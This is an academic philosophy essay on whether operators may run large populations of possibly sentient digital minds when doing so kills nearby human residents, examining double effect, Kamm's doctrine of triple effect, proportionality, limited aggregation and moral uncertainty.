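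Kamm finds it hard to accept that citizens may resist a justified tax in the way the man may send back the trolley. She thinks a state may punish people who resist such taxes, but that punishing the man would be wrong. The residents would have to pay if a legislature fairly taxed their electricity to support digital minds. But if the computers were about to kill them, the residents could shut the computers down, and the state could not rightly punish them for it, even if the operator had been permitted to start the computers.

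## May an operator proceed because human deaths will free resources?

The operator in Vacancy would not have started the minds if it had expected the ten residents to survive and keep using power. The doctrine of double effect leaves it unclear whether this operator intends the deaths. Kamm's doctrine of triple effect adds the possibility that an agent acts because a harm will occur but does not intend it.

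### The host and her guests

Kamm (2007) discusses the doctrine in a chapter of *Intricate Ethics* where she also argues that a rational agent need not intend the means to her end. Her main illustration is the Party Case, which Liao sets out in *The Loop Case and Kamm's Doctrine of Triple Effect*. A host wants to give a party to have fun. She knows that it will leave a big mess, and she would not give it if she had to clean up alone. But she also knows that her guests will feel indebted to her and help clean up, so she goes ahead.

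The host gives the party *because* her guests will feel indebted, since otherwise she would have cancelled it. Kamm denies that she gives it *in order to* make them feel indebted. Their sense of debt removes an objection to the party, but her aim is still to have fun. Kamm (2025) draws the same distinction more briefly in *Intention and Genocide*, with the example of someone who may decide to go on living because she will not be in pain, but not in order to avoid pain.

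Kamm uses the distinction to explain Thomson's Loop Case, in which the side track leads back to the five people, and the trolley stops only by hitting a man on that track. Thomson thought this case refuted the doctrine of double effect. Hitting the man is as necessary for saving the five as it would be if someone had pushed him in front of the trolley, so anyone who turns the trolley seems to intend to hit him. Yet she thought turning the trolley was permissible, because she could not see how an extra bit of track could make a difference. According to Otsuka (2008), in *Double Effect, Triple Effect and the Trolley Problem*, most philosophers who have written about the case agree with her, although respondents to an online test split about evenly.

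On Kamm's account, the agent turns the trolley to stop it from hitting the five from the front. Turning it creates a new problem, because the trolley will now come at them from behind, but the man's body will stop it. The agent turns the trolley because it will hit him, but not in order to hit him.

In the Munitions Grief Case, bombers destroy a munitions plant, and the explosion kills several children. The enemy would normally rebuild the plant so quickly that bombing it would be pointless, but the children's parents will be too grief-stricken to rebuild it. The bombers therefore go ahead only because the children will die. Kamm thinks they still do not intend the deaths, because they intend to destroy the plant and the parents' grief only keeps it from being rebuilt.

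### Nothing extra

On Kamm's view, an agent may take advantage of a harm that her act will cause anyway, but she may not do anything extra to make sure it happens. If the children survive the explosion, the bombers may not drop another bomb on them. Or suppose the trolley in Loop would jump over the man unless someone gave it an extra push. The push is not needed to get the trolley away from the five, so its only purpose would be to make the trolley hit him. For Kamm, giving the push would be like toppling a man from a bridge.

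This limit separates Vacancy from Clearance, where the operator kills the residents in a separate act whose only purpose is to free power. In Vacancy, the operator only starts the minds, which it also has a reason to do for their welfare. If the residents unexpectedly survived, the operator in Clearance would have to try again to kill them. The operator in Vacancy would have to let the power run out if it kept to Kamm's limit.

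Kamm also thinks that an agent who turns the trolley in Loop and then passes up a chance to save the man intends him to be hit. According to Liao, she reasons that the agent may turn the trolley and then try to push the man clear. If the agent succeeds, the five will die, but they will be no worse off than if the agent had never intervened. By the same reasoning, the operator in Vacancy would have to rescue the residents if it got the chance, even though the minds would then lose their power. A company that started the minds only because it expected the residents to die might be reluctant to rescue them.

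### Did the minds cause the shortage?

Kamm also considers what the deaths are needed for, even if the operator does not intend them. For example, suppose the residents use 15 units of power a day, the minds need 8, and the common supply provides 20. There is no shortage until the minds start running, when total demand rises to 23. The residents' deaths then reduce demand to 8.

Now suppose that a drought has already cut the supply to 10 units. The residents are draining the reservoir, and it will be empty by midwinter whether or not the operator starts any minds. The residents could then burn firewood, but the minds would have no alternative. If the minds' heat kills the residents, demand again falls to 8 and the reservoir begins to refill.

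When the supply is 20 units, Vacancy resembles Loop. Kamm judges Loop by setting aside any new threat that turning the trolley creates. The five would then be free of every threat they faced before anyone acted. She calls this the "structural equivalent" of the greater good, because it would be the greater good if the returning trolley did not undermine it. Hitting the man sustains what the agent has already achieved. At the data centre, if we set aside the shortage the minds cause, a million minds have good lives, and the deaths sustain those lives.

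After the drought, Vacancy looks more like the original Tractor Case, where only a man's body can stop the tractor. The drought is like the tractor because it would cut off the minds' power whatever the operator did, and only the deaths prevent this. In the Tractor Case, the tractor is still coming after the trolley is turned, so the five people are not yet safe, and the man's being hit has to *produce* their safety rather than sustain it. Kamm thinks that a harm needed to produce a greater good should itself come from something that already has part of that good as its noncausal flip side. The harm in the Tractor Case does not, so she doubts that turning the trolley is permissible, although in her lectures she describes this only as a "possible difference" from Loop.

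The comparison is imperfect. Minds that started running in autumn would have some weeks of good life before the reservoir was empty, whereas the five people in the Tractor Case gain almost nothing from escaping the trolley if the tractor then kills them.

It is also hard to believe that so much depends on when the shortage began. If the operator installed a small generator after the drought, adding 6 units to the supply, the residents would have enough for themselves, and there would be no shortage until the minds started running. The case would again resemble Loop, yet the minds would still need the residents to die. Kamm could correctly answer that the generator ends the original shortage by innocent means, but the deaths would be no less necessary.

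Even without the drought, Vacancy faces the same objections as Heat under Kamm's principle of permissible harm, including that no one could complain if new minds were never created. The comparison with Loop therefore works best when the operator moves existing minds out of a flood and their arrival overloads the local supply.

### Is there a worthwhile aim without the deaths?

Liao accepts that the host in the Party Case may not intend her guests to feel indebted, because she has a sensible aim that does not depend on it. But he finds it implausible that anyone in Loop aims to stop the trolley from hitting five people *from the front*. Being hit from behind would be just as deadly, and could happen sooner. So the agent must aim to stop the trolley from hitting the five at all, and hitting the man is a means to that.

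Otsuka raises a related problem. If we set aside the fact that the man's body will stop the trolley, turning it does not lessen the danger to the five, so it is hard to see what the agent has achieved that the collision could sustain.

In *Triple effect, looping trolley and felix culpa*, Pruss (2022) argues that Kamm also misdescribes the danger that the trolley will hit the five from behind. She treats this danger as a reason against turning the trolley, and the man's presence as defeating that reason. But because the man is on the track, the trolley was never going to reach the five that way, so someone who learned that he was there would discover that the danger did not exist.

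How much these objections matter for Vacancy depends on how long the minds would run if nobody died. If the power would fail after one second, the operator could hardly claim to be running the minds for the sake of that second, and the deaths would be a means to almost everything it wanted. But if the reservoir would last thirty years, the minds would have thirty good years that didn't depend on anyone's death.

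The operator might object to creating minds that it would later have to shut down, perhaps because they would dread being shut down. The residents' deaths would remove that objection, much as the guests' help removes the host's objection to the mess. This could explain why the operator proceeds *only* because the residents will die, which may otherwise seem odd. This version of Vacancy fits the doctrine of triple effect best.

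Otsuka doubts that anyone can find a moral difference between loop cases and toppling a man from a bridge. He describes a case of Derek Parfit's in which the side track leads back to the five, as in loop cases, but nobody is on it. As the trolley travels along this track, it presses a lever that makes a man fall from a bridge into its path, and his body stops the trolley. Parfit told Otsuka that Kamm had, in conversation, called turning this trolley permissible.

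Something similar could happen at a data centre. Suppose the minds' demand overloads the grid, and an automatic controller disconnects the lowest-priority users, the residents, who then freeze. If Kamm is right about Parfit's case, an operator could start the minds because the controller will disconnect the residents, without intending any deaths. This is uncomfortably close to Clearance with a machine doing the killing. Kamm's limit would prohibit it if the operator had given the residents the lowest priority so that they would be disconnected, but not if they already had that priority.

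### Does the distinction matter morally?

Liao also doubts that the distinction matters even where we can draw it. In his Dinner Case, we invite a very wealthy friend to an expensive restaurant because we enjoy his company. We know he will insist on paying, and we would not go if we expected to pay ourselves. We seem to be taking advantage of him, even though we are not inviting him in order to get a free meal. Liao thinks this is still true if we have resolved not to mention the size of the bill and to refuse his first offer to pay. Similarly, an operator that would never take an extra step to kill a resident may still be treating the residents' deaths as something available for its use.

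Kamm replies that the guests in the Party Case only remove a problem they created, and do not leave the host better off than she would have been without them. Liao answers that friends should not tally benefits and harms in this way.

Part of Kamm's reply applies better to Vacancy than to Loop. The five in Loop need the man to be on the track, whereas the minds would have had enough power if nobody had ever lived in the settlement. The operator benefits from the removal of an obstacle, as in Quinn's eliminative agency, and does not exploit the residents' presence. But unlike the party guests, who made the mess, the residents were already using the power when the minds arrived. The residents also get nothing in return for their lives, whereas the guests get to enjoy the party.

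Liao points out that turning the trolley in Loop could count as using the man and still be permissible, since Quinn asks only for a stronger justification of harmful direct agency. If the same is true of Vacancy, the operator might be justified in starting the minds, but justifying ten deaths would take more good than in Heat.

Masek (2010), in *Intentions, motives and the doctrine of double effect*, defends the moral importance of the distinction on the grounds that whether an act is permissible depends at least partly on how it forms the character of the person who does it. This could explain why it matters whether someone aims at a death or merely goes ahead because of one. A person who aims at deaths trains herself to seek them, while a person who takes advantage of deaths that are a side effect may still hope to avoid such deaths next time.

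Masek's argument would be less helpful to a company that opened a series of data centres and relied on deaths at each site to balance its power budget. The company would be making a habit of planning around deaths, even if nobody there ever took an extra step to cause them.

Masek's definition of intention may also count against the operator. He holds that an agent intends an effect if it is her end or if she believes it is part of the causal sequence that will result in her end. If the operator's end is to give the minds long lives, which they can have only if the residents die, the deaths seem to be part of that sequence. They fall outside it only if the operator's end is to give the minds the shorter lives they would have had anyway.

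### Counting the benefits of a death

Pruss suggests in an earlier post, *Reducing Triple Effect to Double Effect* (2020), that we don't need a separate doctrine of triple effect. He thinks the proportionality condition of double effect may take account of unintended goods that result from an unintended harm.

In Pruss's example, a tree has trapped Alice's leg, and she will lose the leg unless you move the tree now. A bear that is hungry enough to eat only one person is heading for Bob. If you move the tree, the bear will look towards you, notice Carl and eat him instead. Saving a leg does not normally justify causing a death. But Carl's death will also save Bob, so Pruss thinks you may help Alice. You intend only to save her leg, but Bob's survival still counts in favour of moving the tree.

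Pruss adds that the good the agent intends must not be trivial compared with the harm. He defends this with a case from 2011 in which a dictator has locked three prisoners in separate cells. A bomb is set to kill one of them, A. The third prisoner can eat a mint, but picking it up will start the timer on a bomb in B's cell, and the dictator will then switch off the bomb in A's. One person will die either way, but Pruss thinks that the prisoner trivialises B's life if he acts for the sake of the mint, and intends B's death if he acts to save A. He thinks someone who turns the trolley in Loop faces a similar dilemma, because the only thing she can intend without using the man is a slight gain for the five.

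An operator whose minds would run for only a second if the residents lived faces the same dilemma. Either it lets ten people die for a second of digital life, or it intends their deaths as a means to more digital life. If the minds would have had thirty good years even if the residents lived, the operator has a substantial aim, and on Pruss's account it could then also count the later welfare that the deaths make possible.

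Nye would give that later welfare less weight, or none, because it comes at the residents' expense. Pruss's example does not show that Nye is wrong about Vacancy. The bear was going to eat someone whatever you did, so counting Bob's survival only stops us from treating a change of victim as an additional death. In Vacancy, nobody would have died if the operator had not proceeded. Counting the later welfare means treating the deaths as a source of benefits that could help to justify them.

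### How could anyone tell?

Philosophers often use a counterfactual test for whether someone intends an effect. As Kamm describes it, we ask whether the agent would have had any reason to refrain, or to do something else, if the act were not going to have that effect. If so, the agent intended it. By this test, the operators in Vacancy and Clearance both intend the deaths, and so do the bombers in the Munitions Grief Case. Kamm thinks the test is wrong about the bombers because it does not distinguish acting because of an effect from acting in order to produce it.

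Kamm therefore adds another test. Suppose the bombers learned after the attack that the civilians had survived, and could still kill them easily, without risk or detection. If they would not do it, Kamm concludes, they did not intend the deaths. We can likewise ask whether an operator whose digital minds are running would, under the same conditions, kill nearby residents who had unexpectedly survived the heat.

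A case that Liao used against Kamm's earlier discussion of intention suggests that this test may excuse too many people. Your mortal enemy, who doesn't know that he is fatally allergic to nuts, asks you to pass him a tray of them at a party. You had no plan to kill him, but you see your chance and pass the tray. If he decides not to eat the nuts, you will not try to kill him in any other way. Liao thinks you clearly intend to kill him. If Liao is right, an operator's refusal to do anything extra is some evidence, but not proof, that it did not intend the deaths.

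Investigators also cannot observe what an operator would do if nobody could find out. Kamm, writing about how to prove genocidal intent, suggests looking at a series of decisions. If an army repeatedly rejects plans that would spare an ethnic group and chooses plans that destroy part of the group but are no more effective militarily, this shows that the army intends the destruction. Kamm also suggests examining records of the reasons people gave while deciding.

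In Vacancy, budgets would not help much to distinguish an operator that acted because of the deaths from one that acted in order to cause them, since both would include the freed power. If the operator turned away an ambulance, or chose the vent that faced the houses over an equally good one, that would be better evidence that it intended the deaths, because running the minds required neither. An offer to rehouse the residents would also be a good test, because people who move away stop using the local supply too.

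If planning software made the decision, engineers could run it again assuming that the residents would survive the heat. If the software then cancelled the project, it would fit Kamm's description of acting because of the deaths. If it searched for another way to cut off the residents' power, it would be planning something like Clearance.

Kamm does not think such evidence would settle whether the operator acted permissibly. In one of her examples, soldiers bomb enemy combatants whom they could justifiably attack to defend their country. The soldiers are too lazy to do this for defence alone, and act only because the bomb will also destroy a large part of an ethnic group. Kamm thinks their intention is terrible but the bombing is permissible, because it is necessary for defence and the civilian deaths are proportionate. She allows that a bad intention might make an act more seriously wrong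 if the act is already impermissible for another reason.

According to Otsuka, Kamm does not endorse the doctrine of triple effect without qualification either. So on her view, an operator could not justify Vacancy just by proving that it did not intend the deaths. The operator would also have to show what the minds gained before anyone died, whether there was already a shortage, and what killed the residents. Investigators could check much of this from power records and the design of the site, without knowing what anyone at the company wanted.

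## Can enormous digital benefits justify side-effect harm to humans?

Even if the ten deaths in Heat are a side effect, the operator still has to show that the minds' welfare is important enough to justify them, which the doctrine of double effect calls the proportionality condition. A million lives seem more than enough to outweigh ten, and an operator who needed a larger benefit could make more copies. If this is right, humans have almost no protection against side-effect harm from a large digital population.

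### What does the proportionality condition compare?

Mangan's version of the doctrine requires a proportionately grave reason for allowing the bad effect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers usually take this to mean that the benefit must be large enough to offset the harm. The encyclopedia also cites Peter Cataldo's account of the factors Catholic tradition considers: how bad the effect is, how far it depends on the act, how close it is to the act, how certain it is, and how strong the obligation to prevent it is. In Heat, the operator's machines are certain to kill ten people next door, so the operator needs a very strong reason, but nothing on Cataldo's list prevents a million good lives from counting as one.

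Philosophers of war have examined the condition closely, because armies often kill bystanders as a side effect. In *Proportionality in the Morality of War* (2005), Hurka rejects two readings of it. The first, a simple reading he attributes to James Turner Johnson, requires the total good to be greater than the total evil. By that standard, eleven good digital lives could justify ten deaths. The second, Douglas Lackey's, is even more permissive, since it allows a war for a just cause unless the war does a great deal more harm than good.

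McMahan (2014), in *Proportionality and Just Cause*, sets a higher standard. People are liable to be harmed when harming them would not wrong them because they are responsible for a threat. The residents are not liable, so the operator needs what McMahan calls a lesser-evil justification. Respecting the residents' rights would have to have substantially worse consequences than infringing them, and the difference would have to be larger still if the operator harmed the residents as a means.

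Rodin (2011), in *Justifying Harm*, explains that numbers matter for this kind of justification because the victims are not liable to be harmed, so we have to add up what everyone gains and loses. By contrast, if fifty villains attack one innocent person, all fifty are liable to be killed in her defence, even though fifty deaths are worse than one. Rodin argues that the required ratio of good to harm depends partly on whether the agent intends the harm and whether he causes it or merely allows it.

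McMahan suggests that the objection to causing a harm may be weakest when the agent merely foresees the harm (as in Heat), stronger when he acts on condition that it will happen (Vacancy), stronger again when he intends it to remove an obstacle (Clearance), and strongest when he intends it to exploit the victim (Scan). Each distinction could therefore affect how much good the operator must do to justify the harm, without making any of the acts absolutely wrong.

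### How quickly does copying overtake a multiplier?

Suppose that benefits worth 100 human lives are needed to justify causing ten deaths as a side effect, as in Heat, and that benefits worth 10,000 lives are needed if the operator harms the ten as a means, as in Scan. These figures are invented, but other figures would raise the same problem. Suppose also that each of the million minds gains as much as a human gains from a whole life. The total benefit is then worth a million human lives, which is 10,000 times the amount needed in Heat and 100 times the amount needed in Scan.

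The operator may not know whether the minds are sentient. A common way to allow for this is to multiply the benefit by the chance that they are, which gives the expected benefit. If that chance is 1%, the expected benefit of a million minds is 10,000 lives. That easily meets the requirement for Heat and exactly meets the requirement for Scan. At 0.1%, the expected benefit is 1,000 lives, which is enough only for Heat.

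In general, the operator meets the requirement if *pNb* ≥ *R*, where *p* is the chance that the minds are sentient, *N* is their number, *b* is what each would gain, measured in human lives, and *R* is the required benefit. In the table, *b* is one.

| Chance that the minds are sentient | Expected benefit of a million minds | Minds needed for a side effect | Minds needed for harm as a means |
|---|---|---|---|
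| Certain | 1,000,000 lives | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1% | 10,000 lives | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 lives | 100,000 | 10,000,000 |
| 0.001% | 10 lives | 10,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 |

In every row, the distinction between harm as a means and harm as a side effect matters only while the population is between the last two figures. The last figure is a hundred times the one before it, so a population that keeps doubling passes from one to the other in fewer than seven doublings. Even if justifying harm as a means required a million times as much good as justifying it as a side effect, twenty doublings would be enough.

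Giving extra weight to humans has the same limitation. Shulman and Bostrom mention a view on which benefits to existing people count for more than the creation of new ones, but do not always come first. If we count a human life a thousand times as heavily as a new digital life, the number of minds required rises to 100,000 for Heat and ten million for Scan. A million sentient minds would then be enough for Heat, and the operator could meet the requirement for Scan by doubling their number four times.

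If we simply add up benefits, a large enough digital population will outweigh harm to humans, whatever finite multiplier we apply to that harm. An absolute ban would hold regardless of population size, but philosophers still dispute whether the ban on using people gives way when the stakes are vast. An absolute ban on side-effect killing is much less plausible, since it would rule out almost any large construction project that was certain to kill a worker.

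Rodin gives one reason for setting the side-effect multiplier high. He thinks we are extremely reluctant to accept a lesser-evil justification for intentional killing because nobody can compensate a person for the loss of her life, and he suggests that the same point may call for stricter limits on side-effect killing in war. A resident who dies of heat can no more be compensated than one who dies in a scanner. This reasoning supports requiring a larger benefit in Heat, but not one so large that copying could never produce it.

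### Do small gains add up to a life?

One response is to deny that all benefits add up. The philosopher J. Hart discusses a choice between saving a man, Jones, and letting a huge audience watch the World Cup without interruption. If small pleasures add up, the pleasure of a large enough audience should outweigh saving Jones, which most people find absurd. But never adding benefits up seems just as wrong. Voorhoeve (2014) observes in *How should we aggregate competing claims?* that many of us would save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden instead of saving one person from death.

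Limited aggregation is a compromise that tries to fit both judgements. It allows claims to add up only if they are relevant, meaning close enough in strength to the claims they compete with. Kamm's best-known example involves two people who each need saving from death. If saving one of them would also cure a third person's sore throat, she thinks the sore throat should not decide who lives. Tomlin's *On Limited Aggregation* sets out Voorhoeve's version, which we can condense into four steps:

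1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to be helped.
2. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain, and the worse off she would be without help.
3. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim that competes with it.
4. We should satisfy the greatest sum of relevant claims.

T. M. Scanlon generally opposes adding up different people's claims. But *On the Moral Importance of Numbers* notes that philosophers who share his approach admit they may need some aggregation when a large group's claims are weaker than a small group's but still relevant.

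Limited aggregation would protect the residents from some uses of digital minds. Suppose a million existing minds would each get one extra hour of pleasure if the operator ran a program whose heat would kill a resident. Together they would gain about 114 years of pleasure, more than most human lives contain. On Voorhoeve's view, this total does not matter, because an hour of pleasure is too small to count against a claim to go on living.

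In Heat, however, each mind gains a whole life. If the minds already exist and will shut down unless the operator runs them, their claims seem as relevant to the residents' claims as one person's claim to life is to another's. Limited aggregation then allows all one million claims to be added together, and they outweigh the residents' claims.

The result could differ if the multiplier applied to each resident's claim and not just to the total. In the worked example, each death requires benefits worth ten lives if it is a side effect and a thousand if the resident is harmed as a means. We could take this to show that a claim not to be used is a thousand times as strong as a claim to be saved. A mind's claim to survive might then be too weak to be relevant in Scan, as a sore throat is when a life is at stake, and no number of minds could justify the harm. Their claims might still be relevant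 in Heat, where each is a tenth as strong as a resident's. The distinction between means and side effects could then matter however many minds there were.

But Voorhoeve measures claims by gains in well-being and by how badly off people would be, not by how a harm comes about, so this would be a substantial addition to his view. It would also make the verdict depend heavily on the exact threshold for relevance. If a claim had to be at least a thousandth as strong as its competitor, enough minds could justify Scan, but if it had to be slightly stronger, no number of minds could.

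The steps also have an odd consequence even without the addition. Suppose a claim is relevant only if it is at least a fifth as strong as its strongest competitor. The operator can either prevent one mind from losing half its life or prevent ten other minds from each losing a tenth of theirs. A tenth is a fifth of a half, so the ten smaller losses count, and since they add up to a whole life, the operator should prevent them. Now suppose each side also includes one more mind that will lose its whole life unless the operator chooses that side. A tenth of a life is less than a fifth of a whole one, so the ten smaller losses no longer count, while the loss of half a life still does. The operator should therefore switch sides, even though the same loss was added to both.

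An operator could also choose how to divide benefits among digital minds. It could run a million copies for an hour each, or run one mind for a million hours, in which case that mind would have a claim to about 114 years of life. Limited aggregation would treat the two plans very differently even if they used the same hardware and produced the same total pleasure. It may also be unclear which plan the operator has followed. Shiller notes that it is hard to tell where one AI moral patient (a being whose interests matter morally) ends and another begins, because the same hardware and software may serve many roles.

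### One large claim or many ordinary ones?

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a commentary produced for the research organisation Arb Research, argues that Shulman and Bostrom confuse individual and collective claims. They define a super-beneficiary as a single being, but the first route they list to creating one is rapid copying, which shows only that digital minds might become numerous. A large group of ordinary minds could produce a great deal of welfare even if none of them were a super-beneficiary and the group got no more welfare from each unit of resources than humans do.

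The distinction matters because the two kinds of claim seem to differ in strength. If a million minds each have a life like a human's, none of them has more at stake than a resident does. Someone who compares claims one person at a time therefore needs a further reason to favor the million.

Still, most people already accept such a reason in Trolley, where none of the five has more at stake than the man on the side track. The commentary raises a fair objection to how Shulman and Bostrom classify copying, and allows that they may have just put the discussion in the wrong section. But the objection does little to strengthen the residents' case unless combined claims never count.

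One very large claim could be more dangerous to humans than many ordinary ones, especially under limited aggregation. Suppose an existing mind runs a thousand times faster than a human mind and will live for fifty years unless someone shuts it down. It stands to lose 50,000 years of experience, while a human with forty years left stands to lose less than a thousandth of that. If an hour of pleasure is too small to count against a human life, a human life might be too small to count against the life of this mind. In that case, no number of human lives could outweigh it.

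A defender of limited aggregation could avoid this by counting a claim as relevant whenever the person could reasonably put it ahead of the stronger claim. A resident could reasonably refuse to die however long someone else would otherwise live, so her claim would always count. This seems right, but if the strength of a claim depends on years of life, the mind's claim would still be over a thousand times as strong as hers. To keep it from outweighing the claims of ten residents, we would need to limit how much stronger one being's claim to life can be than another's.

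Such a limit might come from the nature of pleasure. The Arb Research commentary expresses doubt that some minds can feel more intense pleasure than others, partly because it is hard to say what would make one being's pleasure more intense than another's. If every sentient mind has the same maximum intensity of pleasure, nobody could create a super-beneficiary by designing a mind with a higher one. But running a mind faster could give it more subjective years of ordinary pleasure.

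### Which benefits can justify a killing?

Another way to limit the sum is to exclude certain goods, however large they are. Hurka imagines a war for a just cause that would also lift the world economy out of a recession. He thinks this economic benefit can't help to justify killing, and neither can scientific discoveries or the enjoyment of soldiers who are eager to fight. Only goods involved in the war's just causes, such as stopping aggression, are relevant. Harms aren't restricted in this way, so damage to the economy counts against a war even though a boost to it doesn't count in favour.

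Hurka's restriction depends on the kind of good, not on how remote it is. He counts it in favour of defending a country that the defence would keep its citizens self-governing a century from now, though many of them have not been born. But the country will probably have citizens in a century whether or not it fights, even if the war changes who they are. The question is how well they will live. Heat is different, because no minds will exist unless the operator acts.

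The baby boom after the Second World War suggests that newly created happiness, like the economic boost, might not help justify harm. Millions of people probably exist because of the baby boom, and most of them have presumably been glad to be alive. Yet it would be bizarre to count their happiness when deciding whether an Allied air raid was worth its civilian deaths. The example is imperfect, because no commander was aiming at a baby boom and the births had many other causes. But aiming to raise the birth rate would hardly give a government a better justification for bombing a town.

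Shulman and Bostrom might reply that excluding new happiness leads to the strict person-affecting view, which they reject because of what it implies about climate change. The Arb Research commentary argues that these are separate claims. Someone can think that creating happy people is neutral without thinking that an act is good only if it makes a particular person better off, and so can still object to policies that give future people worse lives. A more moderate position is that a million new lives are a good reason to build a data centre but cannot help to justify killing anyone.

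McMahan's work on war makes this exclusion harder to defend. He once argued that only the goods in a war's just cause can count towards its justification, but he now considers that a mistake. If a war would cause economic hardship for some civilians but far greater economic benefits for others, he thinks the benefits could outweigh the hardship. He accepts that some goods may not count against some kinds of harm, which suggests that whether a good counts may depend on the harm it has to justify. For example, new digital happiness might justify higher electricity bills for the residents, but not their deaths.

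McMahan also questions the contrast between preventing harm and giving people something good. He points out that saving someone's life lets her go on enjoying good things and does not prevent an experience that is bad in itself. Yet it can be permissible to hurt her in order to save her. Since future enjoyment can justify harm in a rescue, anyone who thinks the same amount of enjoyment in a new mind could not justify it needs to explain why.

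The best explanation is that the rescued person would otherwise have lost something. McMahan says an act harms someone, in the sense relevant to proportionality, if it is worse for her than if the agent had not done it. Similarly, failing to rescue existing minds is worse for them, but failing to create new ones is not worse for any mind. This difference also supports the complaint condition that Kamm adds to her principle. It is a better basis for exclusion than Hurka's list, because Hurka admits he can find no single feature that explains which goods the list includes. Philosophers drew up that list for wars, so we cannot use it to settle a new kind of case unless we know why it includes the goods it does.

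Even with a good reason to exclude new happiness, residents could still be harmed for the sake of other large benefits. Shulman and Bostrom note that minds that already exist could gain from running faster, and these gains count even on a person-affecting view. An operator might therefore create a few minds without harming anyone, then later claim that thousands of extra years for each of them justify a resident's death. To reject that claim, we would also have to exclude some very large improvements to lives that are already good.

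New happiness might also count as a supplement to other justifications. Hurka thinks some goods can't justify starting a war but can add to the case for it once there is a sufficient cause. For example, he thinks the repression of Afghan women was probably not enough to justify the war in 2001, but that improving their lives helped to make the war proportionate once the Taliban were sheltering terrorists. By analogy, creating happy minds might not justify ten deaths, but might add to the case for rescuing existing minds. The supplement would need its own limit, because otherwise an operator could rescue one mind and create a million more, and almost all of the justification would come from the new minds.

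Shulman and Bostrom describe asymmetric views, on which we have strong reasons to avoid creating miserable minds but no similar reason to create happy ones. On such a view, the operator in Heat could not count the minds' happiness in its favour but would have to count any risk that they would suffer. On one version, we must also keep the total welfare of the future above zero, so new happiness would count if it were needed to offset misery elsewhere.

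### What if the minds might feel nothing?

The worked example multiplies benefits by the chance that the minds are sentient, and anyone judging proportionality before acting has to do something similar. Hurka's later *Proportionality and Necessity* (2014) holds that a war with little or no chance of achieving its goods is wrong because its destructiveness is out of proportion to its expected benefits. But if the possible benefit is large enough, the expected benefit can be large even when the chance of achieving it is small.

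In his earlier paper, Hurka distinguishes an objective version of the condition, based on what an act actually achieves, from a subjective version, based on what is likely given the agent's evidence. At a 1% chance of sentience, running a million minds in Heat would meet the subjective version in the worked example. But it would have a 99% chance of failing the objective version, because if the minds are not sentient, ten people would die and nobody would benefit. Running more copies of the same software raises the expected benefit but leaves the chance of killing ten people without benefiting anyone at 99%.

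That chance does not show that the operator must hold back. Suppose a flood is heading for a city of a million people. The city has probably been evacuated, but there is a 1% chance that everyone is still there. An official could divert the flood, but this would kill ten farmers. Many people would think she should divert it, even though doing so would probably save no one. Uncertainty about whether anyone would benefit therefore does not seem to rule out killing people as a side effect. However, the official can base her estimate on records of earlier evacuations, whereas the operator has to rely on disputed theories of consciousness and can't check its estimate against past cases.

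The operator also needs to know whether the minds' lives would be good. Caviola and Saad asked experts about the net welfare of all digital minds ten years after the first one is created. The median answer was 5 on a scale from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive), where 4 is roughly neutral, but 20% of the experts expected it to be negative. Suppose, for illustration, that a million minds have a 1% chance of being sentient and that, if they are, there is a 20% chance that their lives will be as bad as good lives are good. The expected benefit then falls from 10,000 good lives to the equivalent of 6,000, which is still enough for Heat but no longer enough for Scan. On an asymmetric view, only the bad lives count, so creating the minds would add an expected 2,000 miserable lives to the ten deaths.

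Some philosophers think we may ignore very small probabilities. If the cut-off were one in ten thousand, an operator could not justify ten deaths by the benefits to a billion copies of a program that has a one-in-100,000 chance of being sentient. Philosophers who accept a cut-off generally put it at one in ten thousand or lower, and some put it below one in 100,000, in which case this program would still count. No cut-off in that range would exclude the probabilities of 1% and 0.1% used in the worked examples.

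A cut-off also gives strange results when there are many small chances. Suppose companies run 20,000 kinds of software, each with an independent one-in-20,000 chance of being sentient. Someone who ignored each chance would be ignoring a 63% chance that at least one kind is sentient. We could apply the cut-off to all the software together, but then whether one company may ignore its own program would depend on what other companies run.

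A milder alternative is to be averse to risk without ignoring any probability. Zuradzki, in a commentary on Jonathan Birch's book *The Edge of Sentience*, argues that competing forms of risk aversion lead to different policies. In Heat, one form would make the operator especially reluctant to shut down minds that might be sentient, while another would make it especially reluctant to kill ten people for nothing. The second seems more appropriate when the minds do not exist yet, because no mind suffers or dies if the operator holds back. When the minds already exist, there are possible victims on both sides, so telling the operator to be cautious does not settle what it should do.

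A risk-averse operator could also try to reduce this risk by running a thousand copies each of a thousand different programs, instead of a million copies of one. If each program had an independent 1% chance of being sentient, the expected benefit would still be 10,000 lives, but the chance that nobody would benefit would fall from 99% to less than one in 20,000. However, the chances are unlikely to be independent. If consciousness requires living neurons, for example, none of the programs would be sentient.

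Moral uncertainty creates a similar problem for the limits discussed so far. Suppose the operator is 99% confident that newly created happiness cannot justify killing anyone. If it multiplies the benefit by the remaining 1%, as it does with the chance of sentience, a million minds that are certain to be sentient again have an expected benefit of 10,000 lives. Shulman and Bostrom recognise that some ways of handling moral uncertainty would require us to devote all resources to creating super-beneficiaries, even if we thought this was probably not the best use of them. They find it more plausible that we should set aside at least some resources for existing humans. That is a reasonable way to divide resources, but the operator in Heat must either kill the ten residents or spare them. If it may not kill them because of a theory it considers 99% likely to be false, we need to explain why it may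 kill them for minds that are 99% likely to feel nothing.

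## What must be done to reduce the human loss?

In the original version of Heat, the operator has no safer way to create the minds. Real operators usually have alternatives, such as better cooling or a site farther from people's homes. An operator with a safer alternative can't justify ten deaths just by showing that the minds' welfare outweighs them.

### The duty to minimise harm

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests adding to the doctrine of double effect a condition that agents try to minimise the harm they foresee and consider less harmful alternatives. Pummer (2022), in *Contrastive consent and secondary permissibility*, calls a similar condition Necessity. It fails if a less harmful alternative, itself proportionate, would achieve the same good.

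Making more copies can help an operator meet the proportionality condition, but it doesn't help with this one. If a cooling tower would have prevented ten deaths, those deaths were unnecessary, however many digital minds there are.

Pummer's condition covers only alternatives that achieve the same good. The political philosopher Michael Walzer demands more of soldiers. He thinks that soldiers who foresee civilian deaths must accept extra risk or forgo some benefit to reduce them. *Risk Taking and Force Protection* (Luban, 2011) calls this a reconstruction of the doctrine of double effect. According to *Failures of Just War Theory* (Kamm, 2004), Walzer requires soldiers to intend *not* to kill civilians, rather than merely not intend to kill them, even if more soldiers on their own side die as a result. He does not ask them to give up the war, and he offers no formula for how much risk they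 must accept.

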